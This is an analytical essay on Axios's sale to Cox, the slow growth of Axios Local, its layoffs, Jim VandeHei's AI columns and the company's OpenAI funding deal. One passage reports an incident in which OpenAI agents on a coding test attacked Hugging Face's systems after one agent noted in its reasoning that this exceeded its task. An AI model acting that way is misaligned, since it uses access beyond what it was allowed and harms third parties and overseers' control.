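Cox took four of the seven seats on the board, and VandeHei, Allen and Schwartz kept the other three. Management kept control of editorial direction and daily operations. The founders and employees kept about 30 per cent of the shares. Since Project X, VandeHei had wanted journalists to own part of their company, and Axios had told its staff that "EVERY employee is an owner". The 30 per cent figure combines the founders' and employees' shares, so it does not show how much the ordinary reporters owned.

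The deal left out Axios HQ, the business that sells the Smart Brevity method to organisations as software for writing and sending emails to their staff and clients. It had started in 2021, and by the time of the sale it had more than 300 clients, nearly 100 employees and about $6 million a year in recurring revenue. It planned to triple its revenue the following year. Schwartz stopped running the news company day to day to lead Axios HQ, and Cox got one of its three board seats. The founders had given up control of the news company, but Brewster (2022) reported in *An early Axios investor talks about the future of VC-backed journalism* that they would keep majority ownership of Axios HQ.

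VandeHei said the sale would let Axios "think and operate generationally". Paul Hudson, whose firm Glade Brook Capital had invested in 2019, told Brewster that the founders "definitely did not need to sell". Axios said it had always been profitable and still had much of the $55 million it had raised. But its venture investors would want to sell their shares eventually, and this deal gave them a good return. The price was about five times the $100 million in revenue that Axios reportedly expected for 2022, roughly the multiple that Axel Springer had paid for Politico. Rick Edmonds, writing for Poynter (2022), thought that most digital start-ups reach a point where they cash out or find a bigger parent, and that Axios had reached it quickly.

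Cox's chairman, Alex Taylor, said the company invested in large part to take Axios into more local markets. Cox had begun as a newspaper company and wanted local news to remain part of its legacy. It also had plenty of money to reinvest from selling control of its local television stations. VandeHei had been much gloomier about local news in a 2016 essay, which predicted that state and local newspapers and television would be "Gone".

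### A hundred cities

Axios Local began when Axios bought the Charlotte Agenda, a North Carolina newsletter that Ted Williams had started. According to Poynter's January 2022 report, Axios paid $5 million and put Williams in charge of copying the newsletter elsewhere, beginning with four more cities. Each new market got two reporters, who produced a weekday morning newsletter from their own reporting, summaries of other outlets' stories and personal chat. Axios chose cities partly by where it already had readers and advertisers.

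When Cox bought the company, Axios Local was about to reach 24 cities. Axios said it would be in 30 by the end of 2022, and its publisher, Nicholas Johnston, told Edmonds that "100 cities is in reach." Johnston kept a list of 384 metropolitan areas in his office.

Axios Local slowed its expansion almost immediately after the sale. It reportedly took in $8.6 million in 2022 against a forecast of $10 million. San Diego became its 30th market in July 2023, and Editor & Publisher's *Axios Local slows its rapid expansion after missing revenue goals* reported that it would be the last new market that year. San Diego was the sixth launch of 2023, so Axios had ended 2022 with 24 cities and missed its first target after the sale by more than six months.

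Axios Local was still in 30 cities in January 2025, when Axios (2025) announced four more with funding from OpenAI and said it expected five local markets to be profitable that year. In December, VandeHei (2025) wrote in *How Axios is navigating a post-news era* that it was in 34 cities and would add seven suburbs. The total reached 37 in May 2026. Brooker (2026) reported a target of 43 by the end of the year in *Axios Local ramps up expansion again as part of 'path to profitability'*.

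Axios had therefore added 13 markets in almost four years under Cox. At that rate it would need about 18 more years to reach 100. If it meets its 2026 target and keeps adding nine a year, it would need a little over six years. Neither VandeHei nor Johnston seems to have set a date for reaching 100, so they haven't broken the promise, but "in reach" was far too optimistic.

The newer markets are also smaller than the ones Johnston was counting in 2022. Flashes & Flames' *How Axios aims to crack local news* described the plan for communities near an existing Axios city, such as the two Colorado counties near Denver that joined in May 2026. One reporter covers two communities, and each gets a newsletter twice a week. A hundred such markets would employ far fewer journalists than a hundred of the original kind.

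Critics had doubted from the start that even two reporters were enough. Dan Kennedy, a journalism professor at Northeastern University, told Digiday that Axios "can really only skim the surface" compared with a paper such as The Denver Post. Brewster reported that other critics said Axios was opening in cities that already had news outlets, and might draw subscribers away from them by summarising their stories. VandeHei and Johnston conceded that their first cities were mostly prosperous ones full of young professionals. Huntsville, Alabama, which no longer has a daily paper, was a better test of whether the model could help where news was scarce. Holly Moore, Axios Local's executive editor, told Brooker that hiring there took longer than expected and that having less local news to summarise made the work harder. Her account partly supports the critics, since it shows how much the format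 relies on other people's reporting.

The company has cut jobs three times since the sale. It made its first layoffs in August 2024, cutting 50 people, about 10 per cent of its staff. Nieman Lab (2024) reported that they included journalists in Detroit and Tampa Bay, two of the cities Axios Local covered. In a memo written in Smart Brevity, VandeHei cited readers' scattering attention and AI summaries of the news. Kennedy (2024), in *Axios layoffs will not affect Boston*, found the format obnoxious for announcing layoffs. Ashley Gold, an Axios reporter, responded to similar complaints by saying that the layout of the email was not the most upsetting thing about losing colleagues.

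Axios cut 19 more jobs in November 2025, all in product, technology and design, according to TheWrap's *Axios Cuts 19 Jobs From Product, Tech and Design*. In March 2026 it cut 11 newsroom jobs, some of them in local news. TheWrap's *Axios Lays Off 11 Newsroom Staffers* reported that the company had beaten its 2025 revenue goal and was still hiring subject experts and expanding its local coverage. These later cuts look more like a change in whom Axios wants to employ than a sign that it was running out of money.

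By May 2026 Axios Local had more than 100 reporters and more than two million free subscribers, a mark it had already passed in 2024 with fewer cities. Paying members had risen from 7,000 to 15,000 in a few months. Its established markets were profitable, but the business as a whole was not.

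## How VandeHei came to write on AI, and what he says

VandeHei first dealt with AI companies as an executive looking for a cheaper way to run Axios Local. CJR's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) reports that in Axios Local's early days he imagined a "local supersystem", software that would take over the routine work around a reporter. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the sale to Cox, and VandeHei thought something like it could power the system. In late 2023 he began talking to several AI companies and their leaders, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. So he was interested in these companies as business partners well over a year before he wrote his best-known column about them.

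By April 2024 he was discussing his plans publicly. He told The New York Times that AI would "eviscerate the weak, the ordinary, the unprepared in media", and Editor & Publisher reprinted the remarks in *Axios sees AI coming and shifts its strategy*. In a 2024 column for Axios, he predicted that a personalised AI assistant would replace Google search for news within a few years. Also in April, he told New York magazine that he disliked the "welfare-state mentality" of companies begging OpenAI and Google for money, but would be happy to take a cheque. Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* recalled the remark in January 2025, when Axios accepted funding from OpenAI.

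Two columns from May 2025 contain much of what he has argued since. In the first, published in *Axios Finish Line* on 20 May, VandeHei (2025) urged chief executives to stop playing down what was coming. He wrote that AI could hit every job "over the next year or so", and that he had told a group of finance, legal and talent staff they were committing "career suicide" if they weren't experimenting with it. Axios had given all its employees ChatGPT and asked for volunteers to find uses for it in each kind of job, and nearly half of them volunteered. He conceded that AI might never match the hype, but was betting that it would come close in 18 months to three years.

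### The jobs column

Eight days later VandeHei and Allen published "A white-collar bloodbath" in their "Behind the Curtain" column. It was based on an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. He wanted companies and the government to warn people, and suggested a "token tax" under which the government would get perhaps 3 per cent of what an AI company earned each time someone used its model.

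The percentages were Amodei's, but VandeHei and Allen made large claims of their own. They wrote that AI could destroy "tens of millions of jobs in a very short period of time". They said they had talked to scores of chief executives, and that every one was working out when AI could replace employees at scale. They expected many businesses to recognize the savings at about the same time, stop filling vacancies, and then replace workers with AI agents, which use other software to carry out multi-step tasks for a user.

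Their evidence that this had started was thin. They listed job cuts at Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike, but quoted only CrowdStrike as giving AI as a reason. They relied heavily on executives, quoting Amodei, Altman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and an executive at LinkedIn. They also quoted the political strategist Steve Bannon, but no labour economist. Altman supplied "the other side", although he ran a rival AI company. That week, Axios told readers of its AI newsletter that many economists expected something less extreme. VandeHei and Allen did acknowledge that critics accused Amodei of hype, and that he had spent the day of the interview on stage promoting his products.

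Studies from 2026 have found much smaller effects, mostly among the young. In August the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but saw no widespread displacement. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible drop in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Amodei's five years run until May 2030, so he could still be right. But VandeHei and Allen had also reported a "common consensus" that the change would come gradually and then suddenly, perhaps in 2026, and these studies show at most gradual change.

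In a clip excerpted in Grabien's *Jim VandeHei*, VandeHei said Congress should be thinking only about the threat to jobs.

### Warnings about the companies

The jobs column was one of several in which VandeHei and Allen warned about AI. Two days later, in *Axios AM*, VandeHei and Allen (2025) described the government and the technology companies as "fusing" in a race against China. They complained that the risks, including the government's growing dependence on a few firms, received little public discussion.

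In March 2026 VandeHei and Allen reported that Anthropic was privately warning officials that Mythos, its unreleased model, made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Government and AI officials had told VandeHei about the coming models. He had made his name at Roll Call with this kind of scoop, and this one had a similar weakness, because the people who knew most had their own interests, and a company that warns officials how dangerous its model is also tells them how powerful it is.

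Their September 2026 column, in Allen's newsletter *AI's black box* (2026), used more outside evidence. VandeHei and Allen argued that AI companies could not fully control their models because they did not fully understand them, and were racing towards superintelligence "with no required oversight". Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios that developers cannot design a model's specific behaviours as they would with ordinary software, and are "sort of growing it". The column's main example was from July, when OpenAI agents meant to be solving a coding test attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Outside investigators found that one agent had written in its reasoning that this was beyond its task before it continued.

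### The lab rat

VandeHei is much more cheerful when he writes about using AI himself. In June 2026, in Axios' *Confessions of an AI lab rat*, he described a year of using it "obsessively". He spent one to two hours a day with ChatGPT or Claude and kept a computer running several agents, one of which looked for data and trends of interest to chief executives. He concluded that AI was far better than most people think, and "smarter than 95% of the people I know on 95% of topics", though he offered no test of this impression.

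His account of what went wrong is more informative, because he had good reason to play it down. Most of his leadership team had "chief-of-staff" agents, but getting agents to work with each other was "a mess". Someone had to decide what each agent could know, share and act on, and the executives kept running into limits. Security and connections to other systems also caused trouble. He wrote that "efficiency gains are overhyped" until the AI companies fixed this. Three months earlier, at a March event recorded in OpenAI's *AI in Newsrooms* (2026), he had said that anyone who called the technology overhyped was "on drugs or just not using it correctly". The two views are compatible, since a model can be very capable and still hard to fit into a company, but he told the March audience much less about the difficulty.

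A year earlier, VandeHei had expected AI mainly to cut costs and raise productivity. Axios had saved money, he wrote, but over the previous three months he had come to think the bigger opportunity was in businesses that would not have been possible before. Axios had at least three under way, and he now expected to hire more people over time than he would have guessed. At the March event, he had predicted that Axios would have more employees overall and probably many more reporters, but fewer people editing copy and making visuals.

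### Cutting jobs in advance

Axios's product and technology team had 90 people in about early 2024 and 63 in 2025, when the company cut it by roughly 30 per cent, to 43. The layoffs of November 2025 came from this team. Axios published the figures in early 2026 in an article by its chief technology officer, Dan Cox. He said the smaller team had doubled its output in January, and that an engineer using AI agents had finished a project in 37 minutes, when a similar one had taken him three weeks a year before.

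VandeHei added that he wanted to show what was happening because he worried that other companies were hiding it. Few chief executives have been so open about replacing their own staff. But Cox did not say how he measured output, and one engineer's project is only anecdotal evidence. He also wrote that Axios had shrunk the team in anticipation of better AI, so these people lost their jobs because of a forecast. The forecast may have been correct, but VandeHei and Allen had warned in the jobs column about employers doing much the same.

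When Axios cut newsroom jobs in March 2026, Johnston told staff that the company was beginning to see "how AI can help us automate some tasks", TheWrap reported.

### Does AI stay out of the journalism?

Days after those layoffs, on 20 March, VandeHei sent the staff a memo about AI, which Axios (2026) published. He said Axios was in the top 5 per cent of companies of its size and age outside Silicon Valley for using AI, and that "this work falls exclusively outside of the journalism itself". He also promised a "human touch" on everything Axios published.

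The word "exclusively" was wrong when he wrote it. Sixteen days earlier his chief operating officer, Allison Murphy, had said in OpenAI's *How Axios uses AI to help deliver high-impact local journalism* (2026) that Axios Local used AI "from story creation to editing to distribution". Reporters put drafts into a tool called the Axiomizer, which suggested headlines and "Why it matters" sentences. Another tool suggested links for the daily news roundup, based on which sources the reporters said they trusted, and the reporters chose from its list.

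Axios had been moving this way for some time. In January 2025, VandeHei told employees that OpenAI's technology would not write or report stories, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI to fund four Axios newsrooms in content licensing deal*. According to the jobs column that May, humans always wrote and edited Axios stories. But by early July the company was relaxing a rule that a "real person with a real identity" must write or produce all its content, according to Semafor's *Fortune and Axios warm to AI* (2025). In its new guidance, Axios called the old policy "unnecessarily limiting".

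VandeHei's own writing is the clearest exception. In *Writing with AI*, published in June 2026, he explained that he had talked through the lab-rat column with Claude on long walks while training to climb Kilimanjaro. Claude took notes, challenged him and helped produce a draft, and he called the result a hybrid. The lab-rat column had not mentioned this. He now considered Claude a better editor than Allen, his favourite human editor, and CJR quoted him calling AI "a better editor and a better writer than anyone at the company". In March he had told the OpenAI audience that AI did not make him "an exponentially better writer or thinker" when it came to reporting.

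A narrower version of the memo's claim would fit the evidence. Axios still relies on people to find sources, get information from them and take responsibility for what it publishes. Holly Moore of Axios Local told CJR that nobody had to use AI in reporting, and VandeHei warned in the June column that people who let AI do their thinking would end up with "blah brain". But editing and drafting are part of journalism, and by June he was using AI for both.

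### The OpenAI deal

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to fund Axios Local in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville for three years. Axios reported at the time that the deal let ChatGPT use its journalism to answer questions, with attributed summaries, quotations and links. The companies added nine more newsletters in 2026, bringing the total to thirteen. According to CJR, OpenAI covers the start-up costs, including staff and technology, and gives Axios employees free credits for its business tools. In return, OpenAI can train its models on the coverage Axios publishes for free.

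Axios Local plans to have added the same number of markets, thirteen, between the deal and the end of 2026, so OpenAI seems to have funded all of its growth since the deal. VandeHei told CJR it would be "a great success" if each city became profitable within five years. If OpenAI does not extend its three-year commitment, Axios will probably have to fund some of these newsletters itself until they make money.

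The two companies will not disclose how much OpenAI pays or whether the deal stops Axios from suing OpenAI. Axios mentions the arrangement in stories about media companies' deals with AI firms, but not in most of its other coverage of OpenAI or in its job advertisements. The September column on AI companies' failure to understand their models, much of it about OpenAI, did not mention the deal. Neither did the jobs column, which quoted Altman and had a "Full disclosure" line about how Axios approved new hires.

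VandeHei told CJR that the contract was "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted, and that readers could judge for themselves whether the coverage was biased. "The market will set the relationship," he said. This is a poor answer while most of the stories don't mention the deal, because readers can't allow for a payment they don't know about. Disclosing the deal in a sentence in each story would fix this and take almost no effort.

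The coverage gives little sign that OpenAI has bought favourable treatment. Axios has reported on the allegations about ChatGPT's role in teenagers' suicides and on OpenAI's court fight with Elon Musk, and local reporters in cities where OpenAI helped fund its coverage have written about disputes over data centres. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November 2026 story that neither company can have welcomed, drew on more than two dozen sources. These examples can't rule out a softer tone elsewhere, or stories that Axios never pursued.

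In *Axios Partners With OpenAI to "Automate" Local Journalism*, Wilkins (2026) called the deal a major conflict of interest and accused Axios's founders of automating their editorial process. The conflict-of-interest charge is fair, but the automation charge goes too far, because VandeHei says he aims to automate everything in a local market except "the journalist and the journalism itself", though the Axiomizer shows how hard it is to keep to that. Robert Sanchez, who writes two of the OpenAI-funded newsletters near Denver, used ChatGPT to draft a public-records request for a story and to check the documents he got back. Three files were missing, and he had them by the end of the day. He works alone, covering an area larger than Rhode Island against competitors with several reporters.

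Matt Pearce of Rebuild Local News, a coalition of news organisations, objected that a deal like this helps only one publisher. VandeHei agreed that publishers need a general way to get paid for what AI companies use, perhaps one set by Congress or the courts. But he thought Axios, a young company that gives most of its stories away, was badly placed to lead that fight.

Others find him too enthusiastic. A Variety reporter asked on X in June whether anyone else was "starting to worry" about him. VandeHei told CJR that he was "not delusional" and had little time for "AI deniers". He has a commercial interest in the subject, since executives who are anxious about AI have more reason to read his weekly newsletter for chief executives, now called Axios CEO. He advertised it at the end of the lab-rat column.

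### The plan of October 2026

In *Axios ahead*, VandeHei (2026) set out the company's plans. He expected AI to satisfy casual readers of news, leaving Axios to serve people and businesses that wanted information a human had checked. The local "Super System" would track government decisions, community data and coming events to give reporters more time to report. He hoped it would let Axios hire journalists in hundreds or even thousands of communities. Axios would also hold more events and start newsletters for people in particular jobs, such as finance and marketing chiefs.

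Another new business, Axios Direct, sells feeds of Axios's reporting for other companies' AI systems. Peterson (2026) reported in *Axios preps new Axios Direct feeds for AI models, agents* that the first feed was for investment firms, which would pay an annual fee based on their size and the assets they managed. Many of them probably subscribed to Axios's deals coverage already. The chief revenue officer, Jacquelyn Cameron, said that Axios had met its 2026 revenue goal by September, but gave only a broad range for revenue growth, between 10 and 50 per cent.

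VandeHei ended the plan by describing Axios in 2028 and 2030. He imagined that in 2028 it would have the widest journalistic presence in America, and that by 2030 AI would choose and personalise everything people read. He said that parts of the plan rested on Axios's own assumptions. A month later, in Allen's *Surviving chaos* (2026), he wrote that he had told the Axios board the company could see "six weeks, tops" ahead with confidence.
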